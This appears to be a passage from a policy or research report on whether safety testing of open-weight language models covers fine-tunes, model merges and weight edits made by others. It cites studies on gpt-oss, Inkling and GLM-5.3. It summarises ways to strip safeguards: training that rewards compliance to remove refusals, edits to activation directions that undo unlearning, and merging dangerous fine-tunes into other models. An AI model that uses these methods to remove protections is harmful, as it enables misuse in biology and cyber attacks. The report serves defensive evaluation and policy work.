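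According to Tse and colleagues, the framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that model providers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Such rules could apply to a merge regardless of how much compute it used. However, Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that people who upload derivatives don't reliably keep the original model's restrictions.

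Their own voluntary framework calls for new tests after any material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tool use or release method. This would cover a developer's own merge, but nobody has to test a merge made by someone else.

### What developers test before release

OpenAI published the most detailed study of a modified open-weight model before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then tried to do what this attacker would do, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods:

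1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. The data included protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, with access to a terminal and a browser.

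In biology, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Training helped less in cybersecurity, where scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model failed completely on simulated networks unless it had hints.

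OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the fine-tuned model had not reached the company's "High" risk level in either field. It also said that such testing should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. But the study tested only modifications that involved training. It didn't include merges or direct weight edits, and it couldn't have included fine-tunes of gpt-oss that other people had not yet made.

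The cybersecurity failures suggest why later fine-tunes could matter. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as giving up too early, mishandling tools and wasting time on slow commands, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge. If another developer later trained gpt-oss to be a better coding agent, somebody could merge that improvement into a malicious version, though they could also get around the test's limits without merging, by fine-tuning the better agent directly.

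Few developers reported even this much testing. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and found that only OpenAI had reported tests of a tampered model. They note that the others may have run tests without reporting them.

At least one 2026 release came with similar tests. In July, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion weights. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

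Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the company tested "refusal-suppressed variants" for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The card doesn't explain how the company made these variants. Both training and direct weight edits can suppress refusals, so the tests may have covered one kind of training-free change. The card doesn't mention merging.

In August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then other users got API access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, present this as a good example but don't report whether the partners tried merging or editing the model. Staging gives testers more time, but outsiders mostly release fine-tunes after the weights are public.

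### Filtered data and tamper-resistant training

Developers can also try to make a model harder to misuse even after someone changes it. The most promising method so far is filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 work by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. But a filtered model could still answer dangerous questions if its prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. Casper and colleagues also note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

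Filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of science but not for tendencies such as toxicity, and its effect depends on how it is done. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's data and roughly halved what it used from several biology datasets. After training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

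Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data helps protect against merging, because averaging two fine-tunes that both lack the knowledge is unlikely to create it. The protection becomes much weaker once anyone publishes a fine-tune trained on that knowledge, because others can then merge that fine-tune into their own models.

Tamper-resistant training instead tries to make safeguards hard to remove from a finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their method, TAR, survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Developers of later defences have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best of such defences withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

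Methods that try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge have also failed against changes that need no training. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered the knowledge by editing certain directions in the model's activations. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples also recovered it.

Researchers have barely tested these protections against merging. Casper and colleagues write that nobody has yet studied merging as an attack on tamper-resistant training. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) reports the closest experiment. An image classifier protected with the paper's method, MergeGuard, kept nearly all its accuracy, but its accuracy collapsed when it was merged with other models, under every merging method tested.

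MergeGuard is meant to stop people from reusing a fine-tune without permission. It doesn't solve the safety problem, because the owner of a dangerous fine-tune has no reason to protect it from merging. Protecting the base model might not help either, because its fine-tunes would all start from the same protected weights and could still be compatible with each other.

### Do fine-tuning tests already cover merges?

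The case for relying on fine-tuning tests is that they simulate a stronger attack than most merges. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend over $1 million giving a model dangerous skills, whereas a typical merge combines fine-tunes made for harmless purposes. The available results on hazardous knowledge are also reassuring, because merges scored only about two points higher than their better parent. Extensive training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, so averaging it with a few hobbyists' models probably wouldn't improve it much either.

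The Japanese mathematics merge is the best evidence on the other side, because it beat fine-tuning on the same practice problems. So merging can work better than fine-tuning when good training data is scarce, and OpenAI's researchers list limited data as a weakness of their study. New fine-tunes also keep appearing after a developer finishes testing.

Nearly all fine-tuning escapes controls based on compute, as merging does. In the example above, reaching the one-third threshold by training would cost about $7.8 million at the prices used earlier for a merge, so an attacker with $1 million could buy only about an eighth of the necessary compute. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these fine-tuning runs but would still miss merges, unless regulators also counted the compute used to train the models being merged.

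A direct comparison would help show how much risk merging adds beyond malicious fine-tuning. Some months after a release, testers could merge the developer's malicious fine-tune with the strongest public fine-tunes of the same model, search for a good merging recipe, and repeat the original dangerous-capability tests. If the best merge scored no higher than the malicious fine-tune alone, the release test would have covered the risk from merging up to that point. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.
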